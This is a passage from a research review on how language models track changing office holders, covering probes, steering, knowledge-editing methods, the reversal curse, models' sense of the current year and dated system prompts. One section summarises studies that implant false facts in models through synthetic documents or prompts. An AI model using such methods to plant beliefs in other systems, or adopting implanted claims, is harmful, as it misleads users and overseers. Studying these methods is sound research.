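But the comparison changes the probe as well as the model, and each probe learned from labels based on its own model's cutoff. Even two classifiers given only the year in the question, with no access to either model, would score the same question differently if one learned from Llama 2's labels and the other from Llama 3.1's, each using only years after that model's cutoff. The Llama 2 classifier would give any question about 2025 a higher score, because 2025 is comparatively late in its period and many offices have changed hands by then,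 while 2025 comes early in the period for Llama 3.1.

Elbadry and colleagues do not address this possibility. They could test it by training a probe on Llama 2's activations with Llama 3.1's labels. If that probe predicted Llama 3.1's labels as well as a probe on Llama 3.1's own activations does, the labels would explain the result, rather than the models' knowledge. Some of the questions must also concern facts used to train the probes, because the largest comparison uses 985 questions and the fifth of the data set aside for testing contains only about 700.

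A signal that differs between models is still possible. *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, 2026) found that probes could distinguish entities a model had learned about early in training from those it had learned about late, with about 90% accuracy, and that differences in confidence did not seem to explain this. An earlier version, *Fresh in memory* (2025), describes a model trained further in six stages, whose average activations for the six sets of entities lay along a straight line in training order. A model's weights can record the order in which it learned things, though not an election held after its training, so a model might carry a mark of how recently it learned about a holder. However, developers usually shuffle their main training data, so the order in which chancellors appear in it need not match the order in which they governed.

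### Competition between known holders

Elbadry and colleagues suggest that the signal reflects competition between names, meaning how strongly other holders become active while the model recalls one. They base this on steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations, or removing it, and observing the output. For questions about heads of government, they steered with the average difference in activations between answers naming an earlier holder and correct answers, rather than with the probe's direction.

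Removing the direction changed few outputs, or none:

| Model | Answers changed by removing the direction |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0 of 300 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 10 of 237 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 21 of 275 |
| Mistral (7B) | 23 of 258 |

So even if this direction is a sign that an office may have changed hands, it has little effect on the models' answers.

Amplifying the direction had a larger effect. In five models, it lowered the logit of the outdated name by between 1.7 and 6.5. The current holder's logit rose by 4.0 in the larger Gemma 2 but by less than 1 in the others. In Llama 2, the outdated name's logit fell by 3.5 relative to the current holder's, which reduces the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of about 34. When the model's original answer was correct, amplifying the direction lowered the logit of the correct name, and in three of the five models it raised the logits of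 past holders' names. Elbadry and colleagues therefore speak of competition rather than of a sign that an answer is outdated.

The push was very large, as long as the average activation, and could have disturbed many things. Pushing in the opposite direction lowered the scores of both names, so the effect depends on the direction, but the paper reports no comparison with random directions. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* includes this comparison in a similar experiment, on cases where a model preferred an old holder although its weights contained the newer one. A direction computed from the effect of adding a date switched the preference in 29% to 62% of cases, depending on the model, while a random direction of the same length did so in 18% to 31%.

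The same paper provides evidence against competition as an explanation for the results of Elbadry and colleagues' probe. It reports a linear probe trained to recognise the cases in which a known newer holder loses to an older one. On unseen subjects, this conflict probe's AUROC was 0.47 to 0.66. For Llama 3.1 it was 0.60, against 0.93 for Elbadry and colleagues' probe. The tests differ because the conflict probe used base models, read the activations before the answer began and looked for a much rarer condition. But if competition were easy to read from activations, a probe trained to find it should have done better.

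Elbadry and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but two details of their data also support it. Most of the models' wrong answers to changed questions were confabulations, and a model that names nobody from the list of holders may not know any who could compete. In Mistral, the probe worked best at layer 6, but they used activation patching to locate the choice between holders in layers 16 to 19. By layer 6 the activations can reflect the office and the year, but probably not competition between names.

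### Expecting a successor

The most likely explanation is therefore that the probe mostly detects which positions often get new holders and how late the year is. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment, so this is still a judgement based on the published controls.

Even this more modest signal would contain more information than a single fixed pair, because a link between Scholz and the chancellorship doesn't include how long chancellors last. But a model could have the signal without representing offices as roles, since a dated table of past holders also implies a rate of change, as does a general association between words like "coach" and news of dismissals.

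Scheduled departures would be a better test, because a model can know about them before its cutoff. Tom Wolf became governor of Pennsylvania in January 2015 and won a second term in 2018. The state allows only two consecutive terms, so anyone who knew the rule in September 2022 could work out that Wolf would leave in January 2023. Llama 2 still named Wolf as governor for 2024. This is only one answer, but it is more informative than the answer naming Scholz for 2026, because the training data probably contained everything needed to rule Wolf out.

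A probe could show whether the model had represented the rule without using it. If the model had represented it, the probe's score for Pennsylvania should rise sharply between questions about 2022 and questions about 2024, and the score for a governor who could still run again should rise much less. If the probe responds only to the type of office and the year, both scores would rise by the same amount.

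## What happens when a model is told of a new holder

One way to test for a role representation is to tell a model about a new holder and see what else changes. Suppose a model with a mid-2024 cutoff receives a single piece of news: Merz has succeeded Scholz as German chancellor. If it represents the chancellorship as a role, its answers should change as follows:

| Question | Before the news | After the news |
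|---|---|---|
| Who is the chancellor? | Scholz | Merz |
| Who was chancellor in 2023? | Scholz | Scholz |
| What is Scholz's position? | Chancellor | Former chancellor |
| Which party does the chancellor belong to? | SPD | CDU |
| Who is the chancellor's spouse? | Britta Ernst | Charlotte Merz |
| Who proposes new ministers to the federal president? | The chancellor, Scholz | The chancellor, Merz |
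| Who is Scholz's spouse? | Britta Ernst | Britta Ernst |

The row about the chancellor's spouse is a weak test of whether a model represents the office as a role. A model only has to chain two lookups, spouse(H(German chancellorship, *t*)), and it could do this even if it had merely swapped one fixed pair of office and holder for another. The rows about Scholz's position and about ministers come closest to testing for a role.

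### Writing the new name into the weights

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have developed knowledge editing methods, which change single facts in a trained model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a well-known one, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Germany, chancellor and Olaf Scholz, and replaces the object.

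To find where to edit, the researchers applied activation patching to GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, corrupting each prompt by adding noise to the subject's tokens. The MLPs in the middle layers had a strong effect at the last token of the subject's name.

ROME therefore treats a matrix *W* in one of these MLPs as a memory that turns a key *k*, standing for the subject, into a value *v*, standing for what the model recalls about it. The edit has three steps:

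1. Compute the key *k*\* for "Germany" by averaging the MLP's activations at that word over texts with different random beginnings.
2. Search for a value *v*\* that makes the model complete "The chancellor of Germany is" with "Merz", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Germany is a".
3. Change the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

*W* new = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ

Here Λ is a vector chosen so that the new *W* multiplied by *k*\* equals *v*\*, and *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which helps limit interference with other facts. On a standard set of 10,000 edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

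The procedure has no separate place for a date, a predecessor or the powers of the office. Its effect also depends on whether the person or the office is the subject of the edited fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" and changes the answer from France to England. That edit links Macron to England but does not specify who is now president of France.

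### Ripple effects

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested what else changes in a model after one fact is edited. They built 4,000 edits from Wikidata, half recent facts and half invented changes to random or popular facts, with about 19 to 27 test questions for each. They counted only edits that had worked and questions whose original answers the model knew.

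The edits cover 54 relations, many of them about families, but the tests carry over to offices. For GPT-2 XL after ROME, the average scores were:

| Type of question | Equivalent for the chancellorship | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Combines the edit with a fact about the new object | Who is the chancellor's spouse? | 37.9% |
| Reaches the edited subject through another fact | Who is chancellor of the country where Beethoven was born? | 37.7% |
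| Follows logically from the edit | What is Scholz's position now? | 26.5% |
| Should be unaffected | What is Germany's capital? | 37.6% |

The last row matters most for interpreting the others. The model answered these questions correctly before the edit, but got most of them wrong afterwards, even though the edit should not have changed the answers. A missing role representation would not explain why the model could no longer name the capital.

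When a model failed after an edit, it usually did not repeat the old answer. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits, LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights, repeated the old answer in only 20.5%. It gave a non-answer such as "unknown" in 45% and a different wrong answer in the rest.

After ROME edits, LLaMA got 54.3% of logical consequences right when the edited facts were random, but only 22.0% when they were about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because more facts depend on a popular subject. Another likely reason is that the training text often states those facts directly. For example, thousands of articles say that the SPD leads the German government, so a model can store that fact separately instead of working it out from the chancellor's name. Changing the chancellor would then leave the old party in place, even in a model that represented the office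 as a role.

Invented successors also make failures harder to interpret. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) reproduces an example from the MQuAKE test in which the edit replaces Elizabeth II as British head of state with Emmerson Mnangagwa, the president of Zimbabwe. A model that had learned the rules of succession could fail on this edit because the edit breaks them, so such failures are poor evidence that a model hasn't learned the rules.

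### Whether earlier holders survive

Editing a model to name a new chancellor should not change its answer about who was chancellor in 2023. Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *History Matters* with 8,820 chains of dated facts, such as the US presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. For each chain, they found the latest name GPT-J could recall, edited the model to give the next one, and asked it about both periods.

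After being edited with ROME, GPT-J gave the new name in 99.99% of cases when the question included the new dates. It gave the previous name in only 2.41% of cases when the question included the previous dates, and in 1.56% when the question used words like "previous term". After several edits to the same chain, accuracy on all the earlier names was 0.26%. The results do not include the unedited model's score on the same questions, so they do not show exactly how much the edits lowered accuracy. But the researchers had started each chain from a name the model could recall, so the edits probably caused most of the errors. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) describes the same effect with a title that is not an office. After successive edits about the world's richest person, a model gives the same name for different dates.

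Yin and colleagues then edited both the old and new names into the model, each with its dates, and trained the model to predict the dates. This method, METO, raised ROME's score on the previous name to 20.25%. With MEMIT, a successor to ROME that changes several layers, the score rose from 2.22% to 30.31%, but accuracy on the new name fell from 99.66% to 86.4%.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *PRISM Edit*. They found that the representation of the subject in layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 hardly depends on the year in the prompt. An edit Δ*W* at that point therefore has nearly the same effect on a question about 2023 as on one about 2026:

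‖Δ*W* *k* new − Δ*W* *k* old‖ ≤ ‖Δ*W*‖ × ‖*k* new − *k* old‖

If the two keys are almost equal, the right-hand side is close to zero for an edit of ordinary size. The model still distinguishes the years, but mostly in later layers.

The researchers go too far in concluding that representations at the editing site do not distinguish the years. They report a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 between the subject's representations for the two dates, but two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.97 still differ by about a quarter of their length. When they blocked the route that carries the year through layers 2 to 8 of an edited model, the share of facts with both answers right fell from 74% to 23%. This fits the finding by Niwa and colleagues that a name's representation already reflects the year by the middle layers.

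PRISM Edit searches for one value that works for three prompts: the new date with the new name, the old date with the old name, and no date with the new name. The table gives the results for Llama 3 on 1,000 real changes, including employers and sports teams as well as offices:

| Method | New name for the new date | Old name for the old date | Both right | New name without a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
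| No edit | 9.5% | 15.7% | 2.9% | 9.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 12.8% | 11.4% | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| METO | 30.5% | 39.7% | 13.1% | 20.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6% | 49.6% | 19.4% | 34.1% |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2% | 60.8% | 37.4% | 61.7% |

AlphaEdit is a newer method related to ROME that restricts changes to directions that should not disturb other facts. Huang and colleagues gave both AlphaEdit and the fine-tuned model the old and new facts as separate edits. Every method in the table therefore had the old name as a target, so the results show that a better edit can leave both names accessible, but not that a model keeps the history on its own. Getting one name right also seems fairly independent of getting the other right. If the two were unrelated, PRISM Edit would get both right in 0.592 × 0.608 = 36% of cases, close to the actual 37.4%. One might expect more overlap if the edit had repaired a single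 timeline for each office.

### Training on more text

Training a model on more text, such as recent news, does not necessarily preserve the history either. Zhao and Zhu (2026) study this in *Specialists Learn Faster* with invented biographies of at least 25,000 people, whose employers change between 2000 and 2024. Models trained on the records in shuffled order did well on questions about all years, but those trained in chronological order did well on the most recent records and poorly on earlier years, even though every record stated its year.

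Their explanation compares the lowest loss a predictor can reach with and without the year:

benefit of the year = lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year

Suppose half the articles in a batch name Scholz for 2023 and half name Merz for 2026. Using the year lowers the best possible loss on the name from ln 2, about 0.69, to zero. But if every article names Merz, the year doesn't help predict the name, so training gives the model no reason to connect the name to a date. The one advantage of the chronological models was that they needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact.

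A model can lose earlier facts as it learns new ones even when the facts are not about successions. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that learned twenty different facts one after another. Varied examples helped it remember them, but it still answered fewer than half of the questions about the first nineteen correctly. Later training can also undo an edit. In a case from *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), it removed the edited answer "Philadelphia", and the model then answered "London" instead of the original "Paris".

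Models apply a new fact more widely after training on long documents than after single-sentence edits. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents about each of 24 false facts, including news articles and textbook passages, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. The model then used the false fact in coding tasks, in questions about its consequences and in rough estimates that depended on it through several steps. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests. The model trained on documents also usually kept asserting the false fact in a four-turn debate with another model.

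News of a successor would resemble the study's false events set after the training cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS. These were among the easiest facts to implant, and in a smaller Llama model linear probes could not distinguish them from true statements. But the documents used to implant them came from detailed descriptions of a world in which the fact was true, including some of its implications. If a document about Merz says that the CDU now leads the government, the model can answer a question about the governing party from that sentence, without inferring it from the change of chancellor. A test of whether the model represents the office as a role would need documents that announce only the handover.

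### From person to title and back

A model can also learn who Merz is without learning who the chancellor is. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on "A is B" do not automatically learn "B is A". In one of their examples, a model trained on "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" may learn to answer "Who was Olaf Scholz?" but still fail to name the ninth chancellor.

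"The Reversal Curse" describes an experiment in which GPT-3 was trained on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all with the name and description in the same order. When questions kept that order, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time for facts with the description first, and the right description 50.0% of the time for facts with the name first. Accuracy fell to almost zero for both groups when questions reversed the order. If the name had come first in training, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set.

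The effect is weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. The researchers cannot check GPT-4's training data, and the model may have avoided some questions about private people. But Llama models without instruction tuning had the same difficulty.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that when a model learns to predict B after A, training changes its representation of A but need not change that of B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this by showing that, in a simplified model, training in one direction leaves the weights for the other direction at zero.

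The failure disappears under some forms of training:

- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, and 0% for Llama.
- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, also trained models on text with the word order reversed but names kept intact, which helped considerably.
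- Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words, which raised accuracy on Berglund and colleagues' celebrity facts from near zero to 45.0% in Gemma 3 and 86.4% in BERT, an older model that reads in both directions.

The last of these studies also examined the models' internal representations. Even after successful training, the representation of a fact remained far from that of its reverse, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other. When training never required the models to predict the hidden name, accuracy on reversed facts fell back to zero. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two separate entries, though they cannot rule out a nonlinear link.

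A model can usually learn the link between a prominent office and its holder in both directions, because news reports contain both "Merz became chancellor" and "the new chancellor, Friedrich Merz". Some reversals are also invalid, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out in general terms. For example, "Scholz was chancellor" does not imply that the chancellor is Scholz. Even when a reversal is valid, a model's failure to make it is not evidence that the model stores the office and its holder as a fixed pair.

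### Putting the announcement in the prompt

Models reverse a statement much more easily when it is in their prompt. Berglund and colleagues put each invented fact in GPT-3's prompt, with three solved examples, and asked for the reverse. All four sizes of the model scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one. However, *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) studies small models that have trouble completing "The father of John is" even when they can read "The son of Michael is John" in the prompt.

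Models also get other consequences of a new fact right more often when the prompt states the fact than after an edit with ROME. Cohen and colleagues compared ROME with a prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact. For random facts, LLaMA's average score was 82.5% with the prompt and 48.7% after ROME. For recent facts, GPT-3 with the prompt correctly answered 100% of the questions about the new object, such as who the chancellor's spouse is, but only 33.3% of those about logical consequences, partly because it often declined to answer.

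The prompt also reduced accuracy on facts that should have stayed the same, to 69.6% in LLaMA, even though it did not change the weights. The phrase "Imagine that" may leave it unclear what else is different in the imagined world. A plain report of Merz's election might cause fewer of these errors.

Models hold facts from a prompt less firmly than facts they learned from documents. Slocum and colleagues found that models given a false fact in the prompt used it in related tasks about as readily as models trained on it, but often dropped it when challenged. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) report that when Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always mentioned the source. They then trained it on documents about thousands of facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt each time, so that it would treat new prompted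 facts as its own knowledge. This worked less well for events after the cutoff, which the model still tended to attribute to the prompt. That defeated their purpose, but a user asking about the chancellor would probably want to know that the name came from the prompt.

### Crude edits or missing roles

The prompt results are the best evidence that the edits themselves cause most editing failures. The same LLaMA model that missed many consequences of a new fact after a ROME edit could infer them when the fact was in its prompt, so it had the background knowledge and could combine it with the new fact. Edits also damage unrelated facts and work better when they include the old name as well as the new one, which further suggests that the edits are at fault.

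Answering correctly when the prompt names a new holder does not show that a model's weights represent offices as roles. The model can apply a general understanding of succession to the announcement, even if its memory of the chancellorship is only a list of names. Correct answers about who was chancellor in 2023 are even weaker evidence, because the prompt does not change the weights and the model can still recall the old name from them.

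The editing results count against one strong form of role representation, in which a model stores each office once and derives everything else from that entry. Changing such an entry should also change the model's answers to the reverse question and to questions about the chancellor's party. Existing models seem to store many related facts separately, but they could still have learned how offices work.

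A fairer test would compare an office with a title that has no powers or rules of succession, such as "the world's richest person". Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents that announce only a new chancellor, and another on documents that announce only a new richest person. Both copies should still give the old name when asked about earlier years. If the chancellor copy did this better, after allowing for how often the model's training text mentioned each title, the training method would be hard to credit for the difference.

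## What year a model takes it to be, and what stating the date changes

Users who ask who holds an office rarely mention that the holder has changed, and they often leave out the date. The model then has to work out the date from the wording of the question, from its training or from a date the developer has put in the prompt.

### A month without a year

In an informal test, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, was asked to answer in one word: "Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?" It answered "Yes", although Obama left office in January 2017. It gave the same answer when the question named other months, or George Washington instead of Obama. Asked who ruled Germany on 7 December, it answered "Adolf Hitler". GPT-4o, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude and Gemini made similar mistakes.

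People who name a month without a year usually mean the most recent one. A model may instead take "in December" to mean any December. When Gemini reasoned about whether mammoths were still alive in December, it settled on whether the species had ever lived through one, and answered "Yes". On this reading, "Yes" is also correct for Obama if there is some year *y* for which

H(US presidency, December *y*) = Barack Obama

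and there are eight such years, from 2009 to 2016.

A model may also fill in the missing year from other words in the question, as when Obama's name next to "president" suggests his years in office. GPT-4.1 gave "Yes" a probability of 100% when asked whether Nazis ruled Germany on 7 December, but only 20% for 12 December. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, so the day may have suggested 1941. GPT-5 gave "Yes" about 50% on both days, so this explanation doesn't fit every model.

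The one-word answers don't show what the model assumed. When a similar question about Alabama in June allowed a full sentence, GPT-4.1 usually made clear that it was describing the distant past. Its answers therefore show only that it doesn't always apply a current year, not that it lacks one. "Who is the president?" is less likely to cause this mistake, because it is in the present tense and mentions no former president.

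### Two ways to measure the current year

Van Adrichem and colleagues measured what year a model takes it to be in two ways. Their verb-tense test uses openings such as "In 2019 there", and the tense-based year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely than the past ones. They also asked each model for the year with ten requests, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers to get the stated year.

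Models learn the tense-based year in the first stage of training, by predicting ordinary text. The two OLMo2 models had tense-based years of 2021 and 2022 after training on the general collection of text, and 2023 and 2024 after training on the curated one. Counts of the verb forms that follow "In [year] there" in samples of the same text alone implied 2020 for the general collection and 2024 for the curated one. A model can therefore pick up a current year from grammar, without reading a sentence that states the date.

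Instruction tuning teaches a model to state one year consistently, and the years in the tuning examples largely determine which year. Before instruction tuning, the smaller OLMo2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten requests. Afterwards, every answer was 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues then repeated the tuning with altered examples. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1,000 or more, the model still consistently answered 2021. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, it answered 2223.

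Both measures usually fall near the training cutoff, but they seem to depend on different computations. In OLMo2-7B, the researchers found a single direction in the residual stream, at the last token of the year, that controls the verb's tense. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from a prompt containing another year, the tense changed to match that year. They found no comparable place for the stated year. The tokens and layers that affected it changed with the wording of the question, and the most influential token was often the first one in the prompt, regardless of its meaning.

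A model that assumes the current year is its cutoff year is wrong most of the time people use it. OpenAI's gpt-oss models would have been wrong from the day of their release. Some models may place the present earlier than their cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a September 2025 post by the software developer Simon Willison about Nano Banana, a Google model with a documented cutoff of June 2025. When asked about events in December 2024, the model replied that the date was in the future.

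### Stating the year in the system prompt

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's first message. Van Adrichem and colleagues used one that said "The current year is" followed by a year, tried all 351 years from 1900 to 2250, and counted how often each measure matched the prompt exactly. They tested two versions of OLMo2-1B that they had tuned themselves, one in the ordinary way and one on examples with a system prompt that gave the year as 2023. They then tried larger and newer models:

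| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Tense-based year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, ordinary tuning | 50.7% | 1.4% |
| OLMo2-1B, tuned with a year in the system prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The 1.7% is six years out of 351. In both versions of OLMo2-1B, the tense-based year stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the prompt, so it could match only when the target year fell in that range. Size doesn't determine whether a model shifts its tense, as the two larger Gemma models show, but the largest Qwen model did so for more than half of the years.

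A model only has to copy a number from the prompt to give the stated year, and tuning on examples with such a prompt teaches it to do so. The habit of choosing "was" after "In 2005 there" comes from an enormous number of sentences, and one line in a system prompt has to outweigh them all. The test is also odd because a model told that the year is 1988 should continue "In 2005 there" with "will be", which almost no text in its training data does. The low scores are good evidence that the habit is strong, but weaker evidence that a model would ignore a plausible date, such as one two years after its cutoff.

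Other methods also changed the stated year or the tense-based year without changing the other to match. Tuning on examples with shifted years changed the stated year accurately, but brought the tense-based year close to the target only when the target was fairly near the present. Editing the weights brought the tense-based year within six years of all eight targets, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

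Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test which of the two years a model follows when it names an office holder and the years differ. If recalling a name works like choosing a tense, a model could correctly state that the year is 2026 and still name the chancellor of 2023. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* reports that a date from the newer holder's tenure made the newer name more likely, though often not by much. That date was part of the question. A date in a system prompt could have less effect because it is further from the words that ask for the name.

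### A bare date and a dated fact

Dated context is either a bare date, such as "Today is 5 December 2026", or a dated fact, such as "Friedrich Merz became chancellor on 6 May 2025".

The date alone can help a model choose among office holders in its training data. If a model with a mid-2024 cutoff could answer either Merkel or Scholz when asked for the German chancellor, any date after December 2021 points to Scholz. The date can also show that time has passed since the cutoff, which is a reason to add a warning or run a search. But it doesn't supply the name of anyone who took office after the cutoff.

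There is an exception when the successor was known before the handover. Donald Trump won the US election in November 2024 and took office the following January. A model with a cutoff in December 2024 could have learned both the result and the date of the inauguration, so telling it "Today is 1 February 2025" would be enough for it to name Trump.

Putting a fact with its date in the prompt works for changes that nobody could have foreseen, but the fact covers only the office it mentions, and it too goes out of date. A developer who wanted to cover every minister, mayor and chief executive this way would have to maintain a very long prompt.

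Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its apps in *System Prompts*, and some of them used both forms. The prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models from autumn 2025, each have a slot for the current date and give the end of January 2025 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. Each also includes a note that Trump defeated Kamala Harris in the 2024 US election, is the current president and took office on 20 January 2025.

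The inauguration took place eleven days before that limit, so the training data probably included reports of it, but very little text about Trump's second term compared with four years of text that described Joe Biden as president. The note was probably useful, then, for a fact that was in the training data but that the models might have ranked below the older one.

By 2026, Anthropic's prompts no longer included the election note. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) gives the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7. The model's reliable knowledge ran to the end of January 2026, so its training data could include a full year of text about Trump as president again. In place of the note, the prompt has a general instruction to give the latest information the model has on any elected official, say that it may be outdated and direct the user to web search. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude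 Fable 5.1* (2026), from September, has a shorter version that mentions "current officeholders".

This is a sensible rule, but it gives the model a stock disclaimer for every office, however often that office changes hands.

These prompts still contain dated facts. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the November version of the prompt for a model whose reliable knowledge ends in May 2026. The prompt includes a notice about events in June, when US export controls led the company to suspend access to two other models until 1 July. According to Willison, the notice prevents incorrect answers about these events. It has the same function as the election note but is more careful, because it gives dates, tells the model that it knows of these events "only from this notice", and warns that things may have changed since.

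Other developers also supply the date. The system prompt for Meta's Llama 3 includes it, as van Adrichem and colleagues note, and the prompt in a Gemini conversation from February 2026 gave the current time. But not everyone who uses a model gets a prompt with the date. Anthropic says its published prompts do not apply to the API, the interface through which programmers use Claude in their own software, so a programmer who wants the model to have the date there has to add it.

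### What a date implies about the holder

The professor who returned from two years without news could give the old chancellor about a 79% chance of still being in office. The same calculation works for any office and any training cutoff. Suppose that the chance of a handover is the same on every day and that tenures last *m* years on average. Divide the *t* years since the cutoff into *n* short intervals. In each interval the chance of a handover is about *t*/(*nm*), so the chance that the holder survives all of them is

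(1 − *t*/(*nm*))ⁿ

which approaches e^(−*t*/*m*) as the intervals get shorter. For three mean tenures, the chance that the cutoff holder remains is:

| Time since the cutoff | Mean tenure 1.5 years | Mean tenure 4 years | Mean tenure 8.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 72% | 88% | 94% |
| 18 months | 37% | 69% | 84% |
| 3 years | 14% | 47% | 71% |

The last column matches how often the German chancellor has changed since 1949, and the first might match how often a football club changes its coach. After 18 months, the last known coach has probably been replaced, but it is still reasonable to name the last known chancellor with a short caveat.

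The formula fits the DyKnow test results quite well. Assuming a mean tenure of four years, it gives 43% of offices changing hands between ChatGPT's cutoff and the test, and about 15% between GPT-4's cutoff and the test. In the test, 43% of ChatGPT's answers about political offices were outdated, as were 12% of GPT-4's. The close match for ChatGPT is partly luck, because the four-year tenure is an assumption.

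Fixed terms change the calculation, because the risk of a handover is then concentrated on a few known days. Take a model whose data ends in June 2024 and a question about the US president. Leaving aside deaths and resignations, the chance that the cutoff holder remains is

- 1 until the term ends on 20 January 2025, and
- *r* after that, where *r* is the chance of winning another term.

The two calculations give very different results around that day:

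| Assumption | 31 December 2024 | 1 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant turnover, mean tenure 4 years | 88% | 86% |
| Fixed term, even chance of re-election | 100% | 50% |
| Fixed term, holder may not serve again | 100% | 0% |

Assuming a constant rate of turnover makes the answer too uncertain in December and far too certain in February. Joe Biden was eligible for a second term and was still running in June 2024, so as far as the training data could show, the middle case applied to him.

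The chancellorship falls between the two. The Bundestag can replace a chancellor at any time, but an election is also due at least every four years or so. Germany voted in September 2021, so anyone who reads that it is December 2026 can infer that it has voted again since. The formula for constant turnover gives Scholz about a 76% chance of still being in office, which is much too high given the electoral calendar. Opinion polls in mid-2024 also put Merz's party well ahead of Scholz's, so a person who knew all this might even answer "Merz", though a careful person would say that it was a guess.

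### Training on dated text

The best evidence on whether models predict turnover comes from an early attempt to put dates into the training text. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* further trained T5, a Google model, on news articles from 2010 to 2018, with the same number for each year. One version was trained on the articles without dates, and another with a short label such as "year: 2014" in front of each text. Only about 4% of the sentences in the news collection mention a year from this period, so the label supplied a date that almost all of them lacked.

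To compare the versions, the researchers built TempLAMA, the set of dated questions that Niwa and colleagues later used. Its 50,310 fill-in-the-blank questions come from Wikidata and cover nine relations, including heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and the positions people hold.

For 2011, the version without dates named Theresa May as head of the British government, although she became prime minister in July 2016. The version with dates correctly named David Cameron. For 2014, the version without dates gave May's position as prime minister, while the version with dates correctly gave home secretary. May was in the news as prime minister for the last two and a half years of the training period, and the version without dates linked her to that office in earlier years too.

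The average improvement was smaller than these examples suggest. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures the overlap between the given and the correct answer, the scores were:

| Years asked about | Trained without dates | Trained with dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018, covered by the training articles | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| 2019–2020, after the training articles | 19.8 | 22.2 |

Both versions had 737 million weights. The gap was slightly larger for versions with eleven billion, at 2.1 points over all years. Date labels also made it easier to add later articles. When the researchers trained the dated version on an equal mixture of 2019 articles and older ones, it learned the new facts with little loss of the old, whereas the undated version got worse on earlier years.

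The gain for 2019 and 2020 came from facts that had stayed the same. The label "year: 2019" helped the model keep naming an existing office holder, but none of the versions could predict a change after the training period.

To test whether the models lost confidence as the year moved into the future, the researchers then took questions that a model had answered correctly for 2018 and changed the year step by step from 2019 to 2029. Confidence in the 2018 answer fell for every version. In the version trained with dates, it fell faster for facts that had more than one answer between 2010 and 2020 than for facts with only one. The turnover calculation predicts this pattern, since an office that has changed hands before is likely to do so again.

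A smaller experiment used 86 statements about the future whose answers were all cities or countries. A model should be less certain how to complete "In 2022, the NBA All-Star Game will be in" than the same sentence about the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. The versions trained on news were most uncertain about things that change often and least uncertain about things that never change. A version of T5 without the news training was equally confident about all the statements in every year. The version trained with dates also wrongly became less certain about the permanent facts after 2022.

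So models can learn that some facts change sooner than others, and dated text seems to help. But the results don't show that a model estimates how long tenures last. A fact that has changed often also has several past answers, and these may draw probability away from the latest one as the year becomes less familiar. The paper doesn't report results for offices separately or compare the loss of confidence with actual tenures.

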